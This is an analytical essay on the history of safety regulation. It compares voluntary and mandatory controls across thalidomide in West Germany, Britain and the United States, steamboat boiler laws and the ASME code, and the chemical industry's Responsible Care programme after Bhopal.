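Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run West German company, developed thalidomide as a safer alternative to barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reports that the drug sedated animals in the company's tests without ill effects the next day, and that even high doses killed hardly any. Grünenthal assumed that people would respond the same way. Its leaflets recommended the drug for anxiety, tuberculosis, premature ejaculation and much else, and advised pregnant women to use it, although the company had not tested it in pregnancy. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that an employee took samples home to his pregnant wife. Their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, and Grünenthal went ahead with launching the drug the following year.

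At that time, West German manufacturers only had to register a medicine, according to *History*, by Germany's drug regulator, BfArM. Thalidomide was sold there without a prescription from 1957 to November 1961, and it injured about 5,000 children, many of whom died young. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* blames the lack of effective drug laws, but also heavy use of medicines and poor communication between scientists and doctors.

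In Britain, a subsidiary of the drinks company Distillers sold thalidomide from 1958 to 1961. *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age* notes that the drug was marketed as entirely safe for the discomforts of pregnancy. British law covered a few groups of substances, such as opiates, but manufacturers alone were responsible for most new drugs they put on sale, as Wilson explained in *Living with Drugs*, a 1966 Spectator column. Richard Crossman, the opposition's health spokesman, said in 1963 that Parliament had "suddenly woken up" to this. The campaign group Social Audit, which quotes Crossman, adds that Britain never held a public inquiry into the disaster.

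| Country | Legal requirement before sale | Years on sale | Children injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Registration, with no safety review | 1957–61 | About 5,000 |
| Britain | None for most new drugs | 1958–61 | Several hundred survivors, plus an uncertain number who died |
| United States | Evidence of safety, which the FDA could reject | Never on sale | About 17 |

Neither West Germany nor Britain had a voluntary body like the AMA's Council to review new drugs. Their experience therefore shows what happened when companies alone judged their own products, which is a weaker safeguard than a voluntary standard.

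### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day limit

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in the autumn of 1960. FDA supervisors gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency and had reviewed only one application before. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recollection that they expected a sleeping pill to be "a very easy one". Merrell also expected an easy review. Under the 1938 Act, the company could start selling the drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

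Kelsey told Merrell that she thought its studies were incomplete and did not support its claims. Each time the company sent more material, the 60-day review period began again. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she repeatedly responded to what Merrell regarded as proof by asking for scientifically reliable evidence. The Act put the burden of proof on the company, so Kelsey did not need to show that thalidomide was dangerous.

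Kelsey's first objections did not concern birth defects. Then the British Medical Journal of December 31, 1960, published a letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish general practitioner whose patients had developed nerve damage while taking the drug. After seeing the letter, Kelsey began to wonder what thalidomide might do to a fetus. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, her wartime work on antimalarial drugs had made her alert to how drugs can affect a fetus differently than an adult. In 1961 she asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, but the company could not supply it.

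In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German pediatrician, traced the birth defects to thalidomide. German authorities took the drug off the market over Grünenthal's objections, ten days after he warned the company. Merrell withdrew its American application the following March.

By a crude calculation, Kelsey prevented injuries to about 4,000 American children (5,000 × 3.3 ÷ 4). This assumes the West German rate of injury. The United States had about 3.3 times West Germany's population, and if the FDA had let the 60 days run out, Merrell would have had about a year of sales before Lenz's discovery, compared with four years in West Germany. The real figure could easily have been half or double that, since sales tend to start slowly and the American product would have needed a prescription.

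The law was necessary for this result, because West German and British officials had no power to hold up the drug, but it was not sufficient. Canada also required manufacturers to file evidence of safety, yet its officials cleared Merrell's product, which was sold there from April 1961 until March 1962, more than three months after the German withdrawal. Thalidomide injured more than 100 Canadian children. Merrell had applied to two governments with similar powers, so most of the difference was probably due to Kelsey's judgment. It was luck that she had the application, which her supervisors gave her because they thought it was simple.

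Wilson thought it most unlikely that any system of control available at the time would have stopped thalidomide, because nobody was thinking about drugs causing fetal abnormalities. He was probably right that reviewers would not have predicted the harm. American reviewers didn't predict it either, but they kept thalidomide off the market by delaying a poorly tested drug until evidence of the harm emerged.

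That evidence came from countries where the drug was already on sale. American families were safe partly because German, British and Australian families had used it first. If every government had held thalidomide back as Kelsey did, doctors might have discovered the danger only in clinical trials or after a later launch. Premarket review is therefore more reliable at protecting the country that uses it than at uncovering unfamiliar hazards.

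### The tablets that Merrell gave away

The 1938 Act controlled the sale of new drugs but barely regulated experiments with them. While Kelsey was reviewing the application, Merrell was sending thalidomide to doctors "for research purposes". Famous Scientists' *Frances Kelsey* puts the total at 2.5 million tablets, which more than 1,000 doctors gave to almost 20,000 patients, including hundreds of pregnant women. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 American births with deformities, some caused by these samples and some by thalidomide that mothers had obtained abroad.

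Merrell's trial involved more than 1,000 doctors, which looks more like a sales campaign than research. Merrell could run it without breaking the law because the mandatory rule applied only to sales. Nearly 20,000 people received a drug that the FDA had declined to clear, and the toll stayed low only because few women took it at the critical stage of pregnancy.

### The amendments of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly to examine prices. Witnesses said that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs, promoted them with exaggerated claims and charged far more than the drugs were worth. A drug company's former medical director testified that, with luck and good promotion, even "a bag of asafetida" (a foul-smelling resin) with a unique chemical side chain could look like a wonder drug for a while.

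News of thalidomide saved the bill that came out of these hearings. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman doubts that Congress would have regulated claims of effectiveness without it. Kelsey's story reached the newspapers in July 1962, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously that October.

The amendments required a manufacturer to prove that a new drug was effective for its intended use as well as safe. They abolished the time limit after which a drug could be sold if the FDA had not acted. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to send the FDA its plan and the results of its earlier tests, and the agency could change or stop the trial. Researchers had to get their subjects' consent, unless they judged this impractical or against the subjects' interests. Advertisements to doctors had to summarize side effects.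 The amendments left out Kefauver's proposals to weaken drug patents.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster that prompted it. This is true of the effectiveness rule, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative and the 1938 Act had already kept it off the American market. But the rules on trials dealt directly with Merrell's free tablets, and ending the time limit meant that blocking the next unsafe drug would not require a reviewer as persistent as Kelsey. Congress therefore passed relevant safety rules together with an older plan about overpriced drugs, and critics have mostly attacked the older plan.

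West Germany had perhaps 300 times as many injured children as the United States, but it did not require drugs to have a license until 1978, when a law passed in 1976 came into force. Its pharmaceutical industry was the second largest in the world, and its government thought highly of the industry. The United States already had a bill before the Senate. These circumstances seem to have affected the speed of legislation much more than the number of victims did.

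### How the Dunlop Committee worked

Britain tried a voluntary scheme first. An official sub-committee under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead recommended an expert body, without legal powers, to screen new drugs. According to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament, the government accepted the recommendation because a full drug law would take a long time to prepare and safety should not wait for it. Two members of the sub-committee dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need.

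The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work at the beginning of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician. It considered whether a new drug's toxicity tests were adequate before a company tried it on patients, and whether the trials were adequate before it went on general sale. The committee then collected reports of side effects, which doctors sent in on yellow cards. Manufacturers agreed to submit their new products and accept its decisions, and the industry's two main trade associations promised that their members would not test or sell a drug against the committee's advice.

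The committee's members were unpaid practicing physicians, supported by a small full-time staff of doctors and pharmacists. According to Wilson, they settled many matters by telephone and worked much faster than other countries' regulators. They formally refused few drugs, because a company that could not produce enough evidence usually withdrew its application first.

This informality made it hard for outsiders to check the committee's decisions or learn which drugs it had stopped, because the committee did not usually name the substances that companies submitted, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1972).

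Compliance seems to have been almost complete. Wilson wrote in 1966 that manufacturers had kept to the agreement since the committee began, and that year the Minister of Health, Kenneth Robinson, told Parliament that the industry was cooperating fully (Hansard, 1966). In its annual report for 1965, the committee said that its lack of legal powers had not hampered it. This testimony comes from the scheme's organizers and an admirer, not from an audit of every firm. But Robinson was planning to replace the scheme with a statute, so he had reason to mention any company that had openly defied the committee.

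### Why companies obeyed

Like the AMA's Council, the Dunlop Committee was a panel of experts that could not ban a drug. Yet British companies cooperated with it, while Massengill had bypassed the Council. The danger of the drugs cannot explain the difference, because medicines in the 1960s were at least as capable of causing mass harm as those of the 1930s.

The threat of legislation is a better explanation. Wilson wrote that companies knew "perfectly well" that legislation would follow if the scheme broke down, and they badly wanted to avoid it. One company's defiance could lead to a law that bound them all, so the trade associations had a reason to make their members comply. American drug makers also faced a bill in 1937, but its passage did not depend on whether they cooperated with the Council.

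The National Health Service may have helped, since it paid for most prescriptions and was the industry's most important British customer, but it's hard to say how much. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of an anti-inflammatory drug, reports that the government avoided controlling drug costs in the 1950s because it did not want to complicate its relations with a successful export industry. If the government would not use its buying power to lower its own costs, it might not have used it to enforce a safety scheme either.

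American law probably also backed up Britain's voluntary scheme. Peltzman notes that most new drugs introduced in Britain came from companies with substantial sales in the United States. Those companies would often have had to satisfy the FDA eventually, whatever Dunlop's committee asked for. Some of the scheme's success may therefore be due to mandatory American regulation.

### What the committee missed

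Britain had no second disaster like thalidomide between 1964 and 1971, but seven years is too short a period to show that the committee prevented one. Companies had also learned from thalidomide to test for birth defects, and many would have done so without a committee.

The committee passed at least one drug that caused serious harm. Practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in 1970, damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its maker withdrew the tablets in 1975. Animal tests had not shown these effects, so a statutory regulator with the same results might well have passed it too.

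Medicines already on the market were a larger gap. In 1967 Isabel Gal, a British pediatrician, reported a possible link between birth defects and hormone pregnancy tests such as Primodos. Officials did not warn doctors until 1975, four years after mandatory licensing began in Britain. Scientists still dispute whether the tests caused any harm. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* points out that the new law let thousands of older drugs, including Primodos, stay in use without further review, and that officials did not finish reviewing them until 1990. The voluntary and mandatory systems thus had much the same weakness.

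### Why Parliament replaced a scheme that worked

Hansard's *Medicines Bill* records that when Robinson introduced the bill in 1968, he said the committee had had the industry's full support, and that a bill written four years earlier, without the committee's experience, would have been worse. He did not claim that the voluntary scheme had failed. The committee itself had asked for a permanent legal basis, and preparations for a law had been under way for about ten years, since before thalidomide's harms were known.

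Robinson's general case was a version of the threshold claim. He said that "new and potent medicines" had brought new risks, and that the existing laws, mostly from between the wars, had never been meant to deal with them. But the voluntary scheme had been coping with those same medicines since 1964. Its weakness was that nothing guaranteed it would last. Companies complied largely because they expected a law if they didn't, and it's doubtful that they would have kept expecting one if ministers had postponed it for decades.

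Under the Medicines Act 1968, a company needed a certificate to test a drug on patients and a license to sell it. Manufacturers and wholesalers needed licenses too, and advertisements had to match the product's license. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, adds that reviewers now had to consider effectiveness as well as safety. The Act also protected applicants. Ministers could not refuse a license because of a drug's price, and they had to consult experts before refusing one on safety grounds. A company facing refusal could put its case to the expert committee, and then had 28 days to ask for a hearing before a separate Medicines Commission. These protections made the state's new powers fairer, but they also replaced some of Dunlop's telephone calls with formal procedure.

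Licensing began in September 1971. Wildeford's idea of voluntary standards as a first draft of law fits this history well, since Parliament kept the expert committees and much of the cooperative style. Hartley and Maynard (1982) estimated the Act's costs and even discussed a return to voluntary approval. An official review, *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), concluded that the Act had "stood the test of time well", but warned against delays longer than a thorough evaluation needed.

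### Peltzman and the drug lag

The main objection to mandatory review is that it delays useful drugs. Patients who suffer because a useful drug arrives late, or never, are much harder to identify than those injured by a bad drug. Peltzman tried to estimate how much the first group had lost because of the 1962 amendments.

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States, meaning drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1. To estimate how much of this fall was due to the amendments, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after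 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs would have been worthless. He assumed that doctors and patients would find out within four years whether a drug worked, so useless ones should have lost sales or had to cut their prices. But new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3% of their markets after both one year and four years, and their prices fell only slightly. He put the money wasted on ineffective drugs at $0.4m in their first year, compared with $43m of benefit to consumers from the same year's new drugs. He estimated that the amendments cost consumers $330m to $400m a year, equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on prescriptions, but cautioned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

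Peltzman also compared experts with ordinary buyers and found that the experts seemed more skeptical only at first. A year after launch, drugs from before the amendments had 14.0% of the relevant sales outside hospitals but only 5.6% in hospitals, where specialist committees often chose the drugs. Three years later, the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% outside. That rise is hard to explain if the hospitals' early caution was justified.

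In his comparison with Britain, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971. Dunlop's committee was reviewing drugs for nearly all of that second period, so British patients were getting about twice as many new medicines under a voluntary scheme as Americans were under a mandatory one, with no disaster on the scale of thalidomide. This is the best evidence from the history of drugs that a voluntary standard can work better than a law. It would be stronger if the committee had also judged effectiveness, because these figures don't show how many of the extra drugs were useful.

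There are good reasons to doubt the size of Peltzman's estimate. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. His model accounts for that drop, but it rests on only 15 years of data. The FDA and others argued that chemists had already made the easy discoveries. Innovation also slowed in other countries, although less sharply than in the United States.

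The assumption that buyers learn within four years is also weak, since many complaints clear up on their own and buyers can wrongly credit a useless drug. After 1962 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. By 1984 the agency had classed about 1,050 of some 3,400 products as ineffective. Many had been sold for decades, which suggests that Peltzman's method greatly understated the waste.

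By the late 1960s, some new drugs were reaching American patients months or years after they reached patients abroad, a delay known as the drug lag. Stricter law was only part of the cause. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that Congress's auditors, the GAO, mostly blamed the working practices of the FDA and the drug companies, which both could improve without new legislation, but the essay itself attributes the lag to the regulatory system as a whole. British regulation was praised in this debate even after it became mandatory, because it relied more on monitoring drugs after launch and was more flexible about proof of effectiveness. Much of the lag may therefore have come from how Americans ran their review rather than from the fact that it was compulsory.

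More recent work has extended Peltzman's argument to larger stakes. The economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though regulators had sped up the process, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Slow review of such a beneficial product can cause large losses, as can careless review of a very dangerous one.

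Peltzman's estimate of $400m a year does not count any disasters the amendments prevented, since he treated their effect on drug safety elsewhere. If they prevented one disaster every ten years on the scale of the 4,000 births estimated above, they would cost about $1m for each child spared an injury, or roughly $8m in today's money. American agencies now typically spend more than that to prevent one death. If such a disaster would have happened only once a century, the cost per child would be ten times as high, and the amendments would not seem worth the money unless they also did a lot of good by removing useless drugs.

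## Steamboat boilers and the laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871

Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, a century before the drug law that followed the elixir deaths. The 1838 law dealt with exploding steamboat boilers, and Congress had to replace it twice. Economists have since estimated how many people died on the boats and how far people traveled on them, so we can compare the risk per mile before and after the first two laws.

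### High-pressure steam and the rewards of speed

The standard early engine, from the British firm Boulton & Watt, ran on steam below atmospheric pressure, which is about 15 pounds per square inch (psi), according to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the western steamboat. Boats on the Mississippi and Ohio came to use steam at much higher pressure, and by 1852 the legal limit for a typical new boiler was 110 psi. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that these high-pressure engines were crude but suited a region with plenty of fuel and little capital or skilled labor. A large boat had up to seven boilers, each an iron cylinder 32 feet long.

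Water under pressure can get much hotter than its normal boiling point. If the boiler bursts, some of that water turns to steam at once and expands violently, so higher pressure raised the harm that one failure could do. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that 23 explosions had killed 77 people in Britain, where it believed all the boats were low-pressure. That was about three deaths per explosion, compared with about nine in the United States, where 103 explosions had killed 886 people. However, some American boats were low-pressure too, and American boats may have carried more people. The committee thought it unsettled which type was more dangerous overall, but said high-pressure failures usually killed the most.

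Speed attracted passengers, and crews could go faster by raising the boiler pressure. The Moselle, which held the speed record from Cincinnati to St. Louis, blew up at Cincinnati on April 25, 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Passengers' objections could have made operators more careful, but the committee complained that western passengers objected to racing less than eastern ones did.

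Racing probably caused fewer explosions than its reputation suggests, because most boilers burst at or near a landing. Crews kept the fires going during stops to save time, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

### What the Franklin Institute found

In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor near Memphis killed about 60 people. Congress did not pass a law, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to study boilers. From 1831 to 1836 its researchers ran experiments, including blowing up test boilers in a quarry.

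The researchers disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. They found that water entering a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, although some engineers believed it would flash into vapor and burst the boiler. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, and they criticized the usual water gauges and the quality of the iron.

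Few people on the rivers learned any of this. The Institute published the report in its own journal and printed 500 copies. Four years later the Senate committee still explained explosions partly by the theory about water meeting hot steam. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts from the Institute's work in a report with a print run of 10,000.

The Institute gave good advice, but no trade body turned it into a standard that owners could adopt. The steamboat case is therefore closer to thalidomide in West Germany, where each company judged its own product, than to British drugs under Dunlop.

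Opponents of a law argued that owners would take care because an explosion would destroy their own property, and engineers because they were on board. The Senate committee answered that owners usually left the boat to agents, who wanted to show good dividends, and that engineers got used to danger. It added that insurance reduced the owner's risk "without abating that of the public". Many owners were also too poor to pay for the deaths their boats could cause, which is the asset limit that Shavell later described.

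### The inspectors of 1838

Alabama required inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state. The Senate had already passed a federal bill when the Moselle exploded, and the disaster pushed the House to act.

The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboat boilers to be inspected every six months. A federal district judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid them $5 per visit. The inspectors had to say whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act did not define this or prescribe a test. It also required "experienced and skilful engineers" but set no standard for judging their skill. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labor.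 In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

Inspectors sometimes took the captain's word and issued certificates without going aboard, and the Act had no penalty for this. The Senate committee reported that inspectors seldom if ever tested a boiler under pressure, although no other method could reveal hidden weaknesses. It also thought the rule requiring crews to open the safety valve at landings made explosions more likely, because this let steam escape and used up water while the pumps were idle. The provision on lawsuits had little effect either, because few people sued.

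The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that unregulated steamboating had failed and that increasingly enlightened federal laws had corrected the failure. Langlois and colleagues tested this view with new estimates of explosions and traffic on the western rivers. Traffic matters because the distance people traveled rose about thirtyfold between 1825 and 1848. The totals and averages below come from the study's yearly figures. The 1838 Act took effect that October, and the 1852 Act reached the western rivers in January 1853.

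| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–46 | 67 | 502 | 9.5 | 71 |
| 1847–52 | 84 | 1,055 | 8.5 | 107 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from the 1838 Act, and attributed the improvement to a long decline in risk that had begun before it. The yearly figures leave some room for doubt. The rate stayed between 20 and 26 explosions per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, with no clear trend, then fell to 10 in 1839. The new criminal penalties or the Moselle explosion may have frightened some crews, but with only 14 explosions in 1838 and 7 in 1839, it is hard to tell. The Senate committee criticized the Act but thought it had done some good.

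But explosions on these rivers still killed about 176 people a year between 1847 and 1852, with a federal safety law in force. That was almost twice the yearly average for the eight years to 1838. Traffic had more than quadrupled, so each journey was safer, but the mandatory rule left a very large hazard because it defined no test and its inspectors depended on owners for their fees.

### The tests of 1852

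On July 28, 1852, the Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival boat. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. There had already been a series of explosions that year. The U.S. Congress passed a new Act 33 days after the fire. Probably no one wrote its 44 sections in that time, and the Senate committee had recommended several of the main ideas in 1840.

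The 1852 Act replaced opinion with measurement. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working limit. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would usually leak or split during the test without exploding. As the standard, a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron at least a quarter of an inch thick, could work at up to 110 psi and had to pass a test at 165 psi. Inspectors scaled the limit for other boilers according to their strength. Manufacturers had to stamp the iron with their name and its quality. The boiler's water supply also had to work whether or not the boat was moving.

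Inspectors now received a salary from the Treasury. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, but to the customs office. Engineers and pilots needed a license, which an inspector could revoke.

Many western owners wanted the inspection system changed, and owners also pushed for licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have stopped owners from undercutting one another by hiring unqualified engineers. The antitoxin makers of 1902 had similar reasons to want a law. The steamboat owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

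Explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. A supporter of the Act wrote to Scientific American, in *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the Act's first seven months. Estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply that the explosion rate was about 65% lower under the Act, and the death rate about 83% lower, after allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and crowding. Their model predicts about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier pattern had continued, compared with the 47 that occurred. At about 12 deaths per explosion, the Act would have saved roughly 1,000 lives in those eight years.

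Better equipment must account for some of this. Shortly before 1852, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which fed the boilers even when the boat was stopped, and glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends were also spreading. Langlois and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their suggestion that federal research may have contributed more to safety than federal regulation did. The explosion rate fell by only about a fifth between 1847–49 and 1850–52, after the Patent Office had circulated the Franklin Institute's findings, and then by nearly three-quarters in the first year of the new law. Gradual adoption of better equipment is unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop, though the law may have sped up that adoption.

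The death figures are reasonable estimates. The Senate committee counted 120 dead on the Moselle, while Langlois and colleagues give 151. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the Act, but the western-river data imply only about 238 for all of 1852. Explosions on other waters may explain part of the gap. The sources agree better for 1860, when an inspector's figures in Scientific American total 125 explosion deaths nationwide, including one late disaster, and the western data give about 111. The mileage estimates are probably less reliable than the death figures, but they would have to be very wrong to hide a fall as large as the one in 1853.

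The new inspection service also made mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury promoted a patented boiler safety guard that practical engineers resisted and that seems to have worked badly. Congress had given officials enough power to impose equipment on every passenger boat, whether or not it worked well.

### The Sultana and the 1871 Act

On April 27, 1865, the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, far more than it had room for, and most were Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Over 1,700 people died, more than the total killed by explosions on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852.

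The boat was sailing with a badly repaired boiler. According to Design World, the heavy load also made it sway, so that water already too low in the boilers washed over hot metal and caused surges of pressure. The 1852 Act had made ordinary travel much safer, but it did not prevent this worst case. It had rules on boiler repairs, water levels and overcrowding, which officials had failed to enforce.

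Congress passed another Act on passenger safety and inspectors' pay in 1866 but did not rewrite the system until 1871, almost six years after the explosion. A major law had followed each of the Moselle and Henry Clay disasters within three months, so the size of a disaster does not explain how quickly Congress acted.

The U.S. Congress' 1871 law, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, put a supervising inspector-general in charge of the whole inspection service. A board of senior inspectors could make rules that had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them, so technical requirements could change without a new statute. The 1852 Act had covered only passenger vessels and exempted ferries and tugs. The 1871 Act covered ferries, tugs and freight boats as well, and also required captains and chief mates to have licenses.

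The 1871 Act also set a more general limit on pressure. The stress in a boiler with a single row of rivets could not exceed a sixth of the strength of the plate. In a cylindrical boiler, the stress is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness. For the standard boiler of 1852 that is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 psi, so under the 1871 Act it needed iron that could withstand about 55,000 psi to run at the same pressure. A builder with stronger iron could now use higher pressure without asking Congress to change the law.

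The western-river series stops in 1860, so it can't show how many lives the 1871 Act saved. The case for the Act rests on its design, which addressed the earlier law's weak supervision and narrow coverage.

### Insurers, engineers and boilers on land

The steamboat laws did not apply to factory boilers. By 1869 the knowledge needed to run a boiler safely was no longer scarce. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* said the conditions of safety were few and easy to meet, and called ignoring them "criminal neglect".

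Private insurers did much of the early work on boiler safety on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it covered, and had good reason to be careful because it would have to pay if one burst. Insurers could also learn from many accidents. In Britain, Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) presented the records he had collected as chief engineer of a boiler insurance company. The insurers' standards were voluntary, but a careless owner could lose cover or pay more for it.

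But owners did not have to buy insurance, and those who went without it avoided the insurers' inspections. Hartford's data show 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897, an average of one a day. Private efforts had therefore not solved the problem across the country, but the figure doesn't separate insured boilers from uninsured ones, so it is not a measure of how well the insurers' inspections worked.

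The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code for testing boilers in 1884. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Two years later Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers who sold across state lines now faced the prospect of different rules in each state. ASME issued a single code for building boilers in 1914–15, and states began to write it into their laws.

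The code had no legal force until a state adopted it. Engineers could work out the details and revise them as they learned more, while the state could compel owners and manufacturers to follow the code if they would otherwise have ignored it. Congress had done something similar in 1852, when it based its pressure limit on a boiler already common on the rivers, 42 inches in diameter with walls a quarter of an inch thick.

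A later rule in the code shows the kind of detail engineers could supply. Older boilers often had a lap seam, where rivets held the overlapping edges of the iron plate together. John Bowditch, a museum curator of industry, explains that cracks in these seams develop slowly, so the code bars lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure service. Inspectors under the law of 1838 were also supposed to record a boiler's age, but the law gave them no guidance on when a boiler was too old.

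## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after Bhopal

States wrote the boiler code into law one by one. Responsible Care, the safety code that American chemical producers wrote in the late 1980s, has stayed voluntary, although it followed the Bhopal accident, which was far deadlier than any boiler explosion. Because federal law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, researchers have been able to check whether firms that follow the code behave better than firms that don't.

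### The Bhopal gas release

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, at a plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction sent about 40 tons of poisonous gas over the city while most people were asleep. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration, and the flare that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which blamed sabotage.

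Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The Indian authorities first counted about 2,250 deaths and later about 5,300. Estimates that include later deaths from injuries often exceed 15,000. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the economists Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, gives 20,000 without a source. Even the lowest figure is more than 20 times the number killed by the elixir in 1937.

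Union Carbide was among the largest American chemical companies, not an obscure outsider like Massengill. It settled India's claims in 1989 for $470 million and survived, so the limit on a firm's assets does not explain much here. Its incentive to take care depended more on the small amounts Indian victims could recover than on the size of its assets.

### What members had to do

Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified its Responsible Care code in October 1989, partly to repair their shared reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

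The program had ten general principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning and the local community, pollution, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), workers' health, distribution, and the later use of the products. They did not set specific results for firms to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

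The association required its members to adopt the programme, but membership was voluntary. Of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied, 130 participated in 1990. These were mostly large firms, so they accounted for about a third of all plants and more than half of the industry's output.

Firms graded their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) describes weak supervision at first. Firms had no deadline for carrying out the codes until 1996, when the association set one for the end of 1999. Only a hired consultant had seen each firm's progress, but that year the association also began giving a committee of its board the names of slow members. A board member described the association's approach as gentle, with no force behind it. A few members reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association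 says it never expelled anyone.

From 1994, member firms could ask for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. About half had done so by mid-2000. The reviewers checked whether a firm had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work.

In 1992, a campaign group tested the program's promise of openness by telephoning 192 participating plants to ask nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and only 17% of those, or about one in ten of all the plants called, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

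### Members' emissions

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant given its size and branch of the industry, and tested whether Responsible Care members improved on that benchmark faster than other firms.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind each year by about 6% of the typical spread between firms. In a second comparison, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were not generally getting dirtier.

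The evidence that membership itself slowed a firm's improvement is weaker. When King and Lenox compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Few firms changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox call their support for a harmful effect weak, but they are more confident that the program did not help.

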